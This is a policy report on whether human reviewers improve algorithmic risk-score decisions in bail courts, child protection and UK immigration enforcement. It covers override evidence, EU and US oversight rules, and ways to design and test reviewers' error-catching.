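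But the judge jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released. The algorithm's misconduct rate can still be estimated because judges worked rotating shifts, so each saw a similar mix of defendants, and some released far more than others. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, three judges release 80%, 90% and 95%, and the people they release have misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 13.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate for a rule that releases everyone below that score. Repeating this for a range of cut-offs gives a matching rule for every judge.

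The result depends heavily on the rota. Without it, and without assumptions about the people in jail, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

### What the overrides did

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of people. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues' 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* still reports the 90% figure, while the 2.4 points and the 69% come from their 2023 working paper.

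The table converts the working paper's percentages into people per 100 defendants.

| Rule | Released | Misconduct rate among those released | Released people who get into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83 | 15.9% | 13.2 |
| The algorithm's recommendation every time | 84 | 13.8% | 11.6 |
| Release everyone | 100 | 14.7% | 14.7 |

If the judges had followed every recommendation, they would have released about as many people, with less misconduct. Releasing everyone would also have produced a lower misconduct rate than the judges' decisions did, but more people would have committed misconduct because more would have been free.

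The comparison with a lottery is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm because it depends on an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, including the high scorers whom judges jailed most often. Among released defendants, high scorers had a misconduct rate of about 29%, against 14% for the others. If the jailed high scorers were as risky as the released ones, the rate for all defendants would be about 16%, almost the same as the judges' 15.9%. Most judges would then do about as well as a lottery rather than worse.

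The finding that judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. It barely changed when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost. The share of judges who did worse rose to 95% when the researchers compared them with a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This doesn't seem to be luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well (correlation of 0.64). The estimates are too imprecise to identify individual good judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with everyone else.

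The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its score in much the same way. They differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

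Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate in other cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

Judges in this court usually decided from the written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. Some judges still beat the algorithm, which suggests that even a short report can contain useful facts that the score leaves out. Because these judges had so little information, the results may understate how well judges do against the algorithm in courts where they hear proper argument from both sides.

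Some of the measured errors may be about defendants' finances rather than their risk. The study counts anyone who couldn't pay bail as detained, including a defendant whose judge set bail at $5,000 in the mistaken belief that he could raise the deposit. The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the stronger ones, and did particularly badly when they set it.

### How judges misjudge risk

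An earlier study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) helps explain why judges rank defendants poorly. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated its decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous people.

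Much of the problem seems to be that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release a high-risk person when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it reproduced their usual reasoning without the day-to-day inconsistency.

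Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their model could cut crime, measured mainly by missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They simulated the model making every decision, so these estimates don't show what judges would have done with its advice.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is compatible with the 90% in the mid-Atlantic study, because Rambachan's figure is a minimum and counts only judges whose predictions go wrong in a consistent way. A judge can avoid such mistakes and still predict less accurately than an algorithm.

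Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) tested lay people in an online experiment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw an algorithm's prediction forecast reoffending more accurately than those who didn't, but still less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but it affected high-risk defendants differently depending on their race. Participants in experiments of this kind see a profile with much the same facts as the model's inputs, so they can beat the model only by combining those facts better. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people weigh numbers well, but it is weak evidence on whether a judge who has read the whole file should be able to override the model.

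### Child protection workers

The best evidence for human overrides comes from child protection, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, often using a score that estimates a child's risk.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced such a score in 2016, on a scale from 1 to 20. The software marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without a visit. For some time, a fault gave the model wrong inputs, often a zero where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

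Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the software marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations look justified, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

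The workers may not have realised that the scores were wrong. They could still open the family's original records, which they had learned to read before the county introduced the score. Workers who took those records seriously and gave the score limited weight would produce the same pattern. Their use of the records is still a valuable safeguard, but it may weaken as the county hires people who have never worked without the tool.

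Reviewers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones, except at the top of the scale. In detention decisions, this is the more worrying error because it means jailing someone who should be free.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could look up a score for the child's risk of removal from home within two years. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores were available. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% difference.

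With the tool, workers got better at picking the right children to investigate at any given score, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than those in the comparison group. The score summarised the family's history but did not account for the new allegation, and meeting notes show that teams with the score wrote more about who had custody and what had recently changed. This suggests that having the history already summarised left them more attention for facts the model lacked.

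Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score did better than either workers or the algorithm alone. The trial supports the comparison with workers alone, though its main result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The evidence for the comparison with the algorithm alone is weaker, because the algorithm did not decide any cases in the trial. The researchers instead simulated its decisions under assumptions that favoured it, and the difference in harm could easily be due to chance. The simulation gave clearer evidence on fairness, since relying on the algorithm alone would have subjected more Hispanic and low-income families to investigation without a matching reduction in harm.

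*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, describes a similar trial in Northampton County that randomised 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. In this trial, though, the gain seems to have come from acting on the score, so it supports giving people scores more than it supports letting them override the scores.

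### Why detention may be different

The Colorado workers had information that the designers had deliberately kept out of the model. A bail judge often has much less to add, because tools like the PSA already count the current charge and the criminal record. If she overrides the score because the charge looks serious, she is using a fact that the score may already include, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges weigh that fact badly.

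A child protection office can also learn from its overrides in a way that a court can't. When a hotline worker overrides a low score, an investigator visits the home and finds out within days whether the worry was justified, though the visit may distress an innocent family. A judge who overrides a low score sends the defendant to jail, so the court never finds out how he would have behaved if released.

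Capacity also affects how reviewers override the model. Both counties investigated about the same share of reports with and without the tool, so a worker who added one family generally had to leave out another, which meant comparing cases. Detention has no such fixed quota in the short run, so ICE officers could reject recommendations to release people while accepting nearly all recommendations to detain them.

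Fear of blame may account for part of the success in Allegheny County. A worker who ignores a low score and orders a visit protects herself as well as the child, and the workers were best at correcting low scores. In a bail court, the same fear would lead to more people with low scores being detained, and this was the kind of mistaken override that did defendants the most harm in the mid-Atlantic city.

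### From bad overrides to automation

Angelova and colleagues say that automating release decisions in the city they studied could substantially reduce misconduct. Their evidence supports that claim, but concluding that judges should be removed from these decisions requires two further assumptions, even if most overrides make decisions worse.

Judging overrides by misconduct alone assumes that misconduct is the only outcome the court should care about. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The man has a 20% chance of misconduct and would lose little in jail. The woman has a 25% chance but would lose her job and her home. Suppose also that misconduct has a harm of 10, jailing him a harm of 1 and jailing her a harm of 4. Releasing him causes an expected harm of 6 (2 from his possible misconduct and 4 from jailing her), while releasing her causes 3.5 (2.5 from her possible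 misconduct and 1 from jailing him). Releasing her is therefore the better choice, even though it would be counted as a mistake if only misconduct were measured.

This objection has limited force in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges also don't seem to have traded accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and those judges tended to be the more accurate ones. The objection is much stronger in sentencing, where a judge must also consider blame and deterrence. A higher reoffending rate after overrides in sentencing would not show that the overrides were wrong.

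The other assumption is that the model's inputs are right. The algorithm outperformed the judges despite any errors in its data, so the result already accounts for ordinary record-keeping mistakes, but not for a sudden fault. If Allegheny County had let the score decide, every family with a missing history would have received the wrong decision until somebody found the bug.

Staff also influence the information used to calculate risk scores. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia. The state's tool asks whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer told her that he didn't care whether a job was on the books. In another office, staff suspected jail officers of falsely reporting that defendants had declined the interview needed for a score. If scores automatically determined who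 went to jail, some of the judge's discretion would move to the people who record this information, and they would make their choices out of public view.

A recommendation can also be worse than the judge's decision even if the scores behind it are good. Dane County's local policy for turning PSA scores into recommendations called for cash bail more often than the judge did, so a court that followed it automatically would require cash bail more often.

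Outside criminal justice, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested an algorithm that replaced managers in assigning cases to analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. Assigning cases is a different task from predicting risk, but the managers were evidently doing something useful that the algorithm's designers had not built into it.

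Rambachan's results suggest letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of case in which judges made systematic mistakes. Doing so improved on the judges' decisions, while letting it decide every case gave ambiguous results that depended on how much weight policymakers put on detention and misconduct. Nobody has tried the narrower version in a real court, where lawyers and judges might start describing cases differently to keep them out of the automated category.

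The largest savings in the mid-Atlantic city would come from releasing more people, which doesn't require an algorithm to make the decisions. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automation at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, before subtracting the cost of any additional misconduct. Few courts would release everyone, but judges could detain fewer of the people the algorithm already recommends releasing.

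## Designing and testing the review

Child protection workers in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low, partly because they could still open the families' original records. An agency can build conditions like that into a review, and some rules now require a few of them. The agency can then test whether the review actually catches mistakes.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including tools that assess a person's risk of offending or the risk a migrant or traveller poses. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the system.

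A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in camera footage. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

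These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement, migration and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

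Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act makes developers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although much of it comes from the setting in which an agency puts its staff. A developer could arguably satisfy that part of Article 14 by adding an on-screen warning about over-reliance, even if every officer clicked past it.

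In the United States, OMB's Memo 25-21 sets minimum practices for AI that meets its "principal basis" standard. An agency must test the AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards and train the people who act on its output. It must also arrange suitable human oversight, consult users and the public, and offer affected people a timely human review and appeal where appropriate. The testing must reflect the results expected in real use. Those results depend on officers as well as software, so taking the requirement seriously would mean testing the two together.

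### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The UK Home Office's immigration enforcement staff use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies "business rules" written by officials to select people who meet certain conditions and recommend the next action for a caseworker to consider. It doesn't calculate a probability. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so Article 14 might not cover a tool like this even in the EU. Caseworkers' review of its recommendations still raises the same problems as a review of risk scores.

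The *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, includes the Home Office's description of the process. A rule first searches the widest possible pool of records. Managers then narrow the results to suit their priorities. There are ten filters, including location, according to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* by Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained some of the tool's documents. Caseworkers get only the remaining cases, in order of priority, so they cannot question why the rule or the filters left a case out.

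The caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation. Accepting takes a click and a confirmation, while rejecting requires reasons. Privacy International also found that caseworkers have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Somebody still has to enter an accepted action in the main casework system before it happens.

Suppose accepting a recommendation takes 10 seconds and rejecting one takes three minutes because the caseworker must give reasons. A caseworker with 60 recommendations who rejects two of them spends about 16 minutes recording the answers, while one who rejects 20 spends about 67 minutes. If the rules were wrong in a third of those cases, the caseworker who rejected 20 did the better job but has 51 minutes less for other work. Asking for reasons is sensible because they can help the designers find bad rules, but the problem is that only rejections require them.

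The Home Office maintains that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and does no profiling. It told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and has a person review every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. It also said that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take forward, not whether to grant an application or bail.

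The absence of targets matters because a target for acceptances would put direct pressure on caseworkers. The separate step in the casework system also gives them a second chance to notice a mistake. But the encouragement to reject recommendations is in the guidance, while caseworkers face the extra work of rejecting them on screen dozens of times a day. The Home Office's figures on how often staff reject recommendations would help to show whether this extra work discourages them, but the decision notice doesn't include any.

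The regulator accepted the Home Office's explanation in a freedom of information dispute. It decided that publishing the redacted parts of the documents would be likely to harm immigration controls, but it did not rule on whether the review met data protection law.

### The complaint about IPIC and the tagging tool

Privacy International complained to the regulator on 18 August 2025 about the Home Office's automated recommendation tools (summarised in *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). It argues that human review may be so inadequate that some decisions are solely automated. It also alleges that the Home Office lacked a clear legal basis, collected too much data and failed to tell people how it used the tools.

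The complaint covers a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The Home Office makes some people on immigration bail wear GPS ankle tags and reviews every three months whether tracking is still appropriate. The tool calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag before moving to a device not attached to the body. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that people with the unattached device must submit biometric information several times a day.

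The tool also recommends either keeping the tag or changing to the other device. According to Privacy International, the reviewing officer can only accept or reject that recommendation. An officer who thinks a person needs no tracking therefore has no obvious way to say so.

The complaint looks stronger on the harm score than on IPIC, which at least puts a person between the recommendation and the action. If the harm score alone sets the minimum period, a later reviewer may be left to choose only between devices, which is a less important decision. Privacy International also describes an unpublished policy that seems to count any time a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions. A reviewer who sees three breaches would then need to know whether the person had removed the tag or the battery had died.

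Privacy International worked from partly redacted documents and often writes that something "appears" to be the case, so its account of the screens is better supported than its account of how caseworkers behave. It has asked the regulator to stop both tools or at least bring them into compliance. An earlier complaint by the group led to action against the Home Office over GPS tagging.

The regulator does not appear to have announced an outcome. Computer Weekly's headline describes an investigation, but the article reports only that the complaint was filed. A later Biometric Update article about another Home Office system, *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*, quoted a spokesperson for the regulator as saying that it was "actively engaging" with the department on immigration, which may or may not include this complaint.

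After the campaign organisation Open Rights Group criticised IPIC and other tools in October 2026, the Home Office repeated its defence that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

### Deciding before seeing the score

One remedy is to have officers record a provisional decision before the software shows them its score. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before deciding for themselves. The participants were not judges, and they assessed guilt rather than future risk, but reviewers of risk scores also have to avoid being swayed by a wrong score.

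Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the score also makes them less likely to follow good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were no slower. This step therefore suits a tool like the PSA's violence flag, which was usually wrong in New Mexico. It could have made decisions worse in the mid-Atlantic bail court, where most judges predicted worse than the algorithm.

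Recording both answers also lets the agency measure how much the scores influence officers. If officers favour release in 60 of 100 cases before they see the scores and in 45 afterwards, at least 15 decisions changed. The software should lock the first answer so that nobody can change it later. Some officers will still enter an arbitrary first answer just to see the score, but supervisors could detect this by comparing first answers with the case files.

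Another option is to show the score without a recommendation. Kentucky's experience suggests that this would change some decisions, since the recommendation there affected borderline cases even when judges already knew the risk level. It would also remove the value judgement in the threshold, but each officer would then have to choose a threshold, and officers may choose very different ones. A court that is mainly concerned about needless detention could recommend release for low scores and show high scores without a recommendation, which is roughly what Kentucky did.

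### Reasons, time and second reviewers

A 2025 experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, *Bias in the Loop*, is directly relevant to IPIC's two buttons. The 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Online participants labelling data have much less at stake than a caseworker handling a removal, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a caseworker with a long queue would probably respond to extra work in a similar way.

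An agency can make agreeing with a score as much work as disagreeing by requiring a reason for either. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) supports this with an experiment in which people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

Giving reasons can easily become a formality. "Flight risk" was enough to explain an override in Kentucky, and an officer could justify any acceptance with "high score". A better form would require the officer to state the fact that mattered most and the document it came from, and would not allow the model's own inputs as corroboration. If the form took three minutes for each of the 60 IPIC recommendations, the caseworker would need three hours. An agency could reserve the full form for decisions that lead to detention, removal or tracking.

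Reviewers need time to find the relevant facts. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues found that people given longer to decide were less likely to stick to a model's prediction. They suggest spending the extra time on cases where the model is least confident. That works only if the model's confidence reliably indicates where it is wrong, which it will not when someone has entered the wrong criminal record.

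Protected time for reviews can require less staff time than expected. Computer Weekly reports that Home Office staff used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. At half an hour each, 1,700 reviews take 850 hours, or about two people's full-time work over that period. This is a modest amount of staff time for decisions about tracking a person day and night.

A second reviewer helps if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer keeps 90% of correct flags and 30% of false ones. In the border example, where 7.4% of flags were correct before review, one such reviewer raises that share to 19%. If two reviewers work independently and a flag needs approval from both, they keep 81% of correct flags and 9% of false ones, which raises the share to 42%. However, two reviewers also reject 19% of correct flags, compared with 10% for one.

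The calculation fails if both reviewers trust the software for the same reason. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs in a flight simulation were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the system or to miss a problem it had not reported. The second reviewer should therefore not see the score or the first decision until after making their own. They should check acceptances of the score as well as rejections, unlike the ICE supervisors Hausman studied, who increasingly reversed officers' decisions to release.

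### Training, explanations and corrections

The same flight experiment tested training about automation bias. Participants who received it were less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to overlook problems that the system had missed. If the same held for risk scores, trained reviewers would be better at rejecting false flags but no better at finding dangerous people with low scores.

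Letting people experience the software's mistakes may work better than warning them. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with only 24 participants, who used a simulated process-control system. Those whose training included failures of the decision aid checked its later advice more thoroughly, although not always thoroughly enough. An immigration office could copy the method cheaply by training officers on old files with known errors.

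Explanations have a mixed record. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants predicted apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at anticipating its predictions but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze tasks when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

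A useful explanation of a risk score would show the officer what to check. "Pending charge: 3 points, county court, record last updated 14 months ago" gives an officer something to verify with a phone call, which a chart of the model's weights does not. People also need explanations to challenge a decision, so explanations would be worth including even if they did little to help reviewers.

Reviewers who find an error need a way to correct it. Otherwise, one border officer can clear a wrongly flagged traveller and another can stop the same person a month later. When the Home Office introduced a border watchlist system called Helios in October 2024, it gave staff no dedicated way to report inaccurate records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer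 change the records. The department added a temporary reporting form a year later. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

Discrimination is harder for an individual reviewer to catch. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants. Participants chose candidates of all races equally often without AI, but when the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases.

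A reviewer usually sees one plausible recommendation at a time, but a bias may appear only across hundreds of them, so someone with access to the totals has to look for it. There is little evidence from courts on measures that might help individual reviewers. The Utah trial published in 2026 tested the effect of giving judges the PSA, not of changing how they reviewed it.

### Why one override rate proves little

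Many agencies could start with figures they already have, such as the number of overrides. But the overall override rate is a poor measure, as this invented example shows. In each of three offices, a tool recommends detention for 400 people and release for 600. An expert panel later finds that 60 of the detention recommendations and 20 of the release recommendations were wrong. Every office overrides the tool 100 times.

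| Office | Detention changed to release | Release changed to detention | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 15 | 85 | 150 |
| C, at random | 40 | 60 | 8 | 92 | 164 |

If staff had followed every recommendation, 80 decisions would have been wrong. Review reduces that number to 60 in Office A but raises it to nearly double or more in the other two offices. All three offices report an override rate of 10%.

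Counting overrides by direction shows that office B never rejects a recommendation to detain, but it does not distinguish office A from office C. To tell those two apart, the agency needs an independent way to judge which recommendations were right.

The override rate also depends on the tool. Reviewers should rarely override a very accurate tool, so a rate of 2% can be appropriate. An agency can lower the rate by changing the tool's recommendations, as ICE did. An agency that publishes an override rate should therefore identify the version of the tool and count cases without a recommendation separately.

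### Testing what reviewers catch

An agency can learn more about whether reviewers catch errors by planting some in the files they check. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. An immigration office could copy closed files, change a fact in some of them and mix them into a training queue. For example, it could list a dismissed charge as pending or add a record that belongs to someone with the same name. No planted file should be able to trigger real action against anyone.

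If reviewers catch 39 of 60 planted errors, their detection rate is 65%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The test also needs unaltered files, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 60 errors.

In one such test, described in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists an AI's suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. An agency that judged its review by its most senior staff's results would overestimate how well its reviewers catch wrong scores.

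Reviewers can also do better in a test than in practice because errors are more common in the test. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If one record in a hundred is wrong in practice, a test in which half are wrong will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch.

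Planted errors work well for testing whether reviewers catch faulty records, but not for testing how they use forecasts, because nobody can say that a 30% risk was wrong for one particular person. An agency can instead give reviewers closed files that are identical except for the score. If 35% of reviewers recommend detention when the score is 2 and 55% do when it is 5, the higher score has raised the share recommending detention by 20 percentage points. Whether that is too much depends on how much better the tool predicts than the rest of the file does.

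Blind re-review is more useful for real decisions. Another officer decides a random sample of cases again, without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample has to include accepted recommendations, where undetected mistakes will be, and some people the system did not flag. A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If 1% of decisions contain a serious error, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

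A second officer's disagreement does not prove that the first decision was wrong. If second officers disagree with 25 of 100 accepted recommendations, the agency should check how often officers disagree about similar cases that nobody scored. If that rate is also 25 in 100, the score has probably not made decisions less consistent, though the decisions may still be poor. The Home Office said, in a freedom of information reply quoted by the ICO, that it checks IPIC every year using a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. This check can show whether a rule selects the people it was written to select, but not whether caseworkers notice an inappropriate recommendation.

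Software logs can show how long each case took and whether the reviewer opened the underlying documents. An average of four minutes per case can mean that every file got four minutes, or that half got eight and the rest almost none. Accepting a long file in ten seconds is good evidence that nobody read it, but a ten-minute review might only mean that the officer left the desk.

Appeals provide an outside check, but the appealed cases aren't representative. If officers detain 1,000 people on a tool's recommendation, 50 appeal and 20 win, the 40% success rate probably overstates the error rate among the other 950, because people with strong cases and good lawyers are more likely to appeal. Some of the 950 may not have known they could appeal. Appeals also miss mistaken releases, because nobody appeals against them. Successful appeals are still worth sending back to the original reviewer, who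 otherwise has little chance of learning about the mistake.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, whose experiment with Yiling Chen appears earlier in this report, doubts that better screens and forms can make this kind of safeguard work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and makes two criticisms. People generally can't do the oversight expected of them, and the policies make flawed tools acceptable by offering assurance that someone will catch the mistakes. When nobody does, the agency and the developer can blame the reviewer.

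The Home Office's answer about testing illustrates his second point. A requester asked how often the department tested IPIC to ensure that it did not wrongly recommend people for interventions. The department described its annual sample and added that "the final decision always rests with the caseworker". That addition does not answer the question, because caseworkers' power to reject bad recommendations does not show how many the tool makes.

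Green proposes replacing reliance on human oversight with institutional oversight in two stages. First, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Then the public would review that justification through a democratic process and approve or reject the tool before the agency could use it. An agency that couldn't show its officers catch errors would have to find another safeguard or drop the tool.

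The child protection studies partly counter his first criticism, because workers in them corrected bad scores and used good ones well. They don't refute his proposal, since they are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. Crootof, Kaminski and Price share much of his scepticism. They want lawmakers to specify the human's job and regulate the person and the software as one system, which fits easily into his first stage.

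In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or biased, and proposes designing oversight with that in mind, much as democracies do with officials. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and share decisions with others, and people could challenge the results in court. Humans would still review decisions, but they would no longer be treated as the final safeguard.

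A more awkward objection is that Green's test applies only to the new tool. Unaided officers also make mistakes, and nobody asks them for evidence before they start. If an agency must prove that an algorithm and its review work, but not that its existing practice does, a bad practice may stay in place even when a better replacement is available. The mid-Atlantic judges show that this is possible. A fair version of Green's first stage would compare the algorithm and its review with what officers do now, and test both equally hard.

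Public approval offers limited protection in immigration enforcement because most of the people the tools affect can't vote. A majority of voters could knowingly approve a tool that led to wrongful detentions, so courts would still have to protect individuals.

Requiring approval before use has precedent in Oakland and Seattle, where city councils must approve police surveillance technology. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The Home Office withheld details of IPIC on the ground that people could use them to avoid enforcement. That may be a good reason to keep some of the rules secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch, which would not help anyone evade removal.
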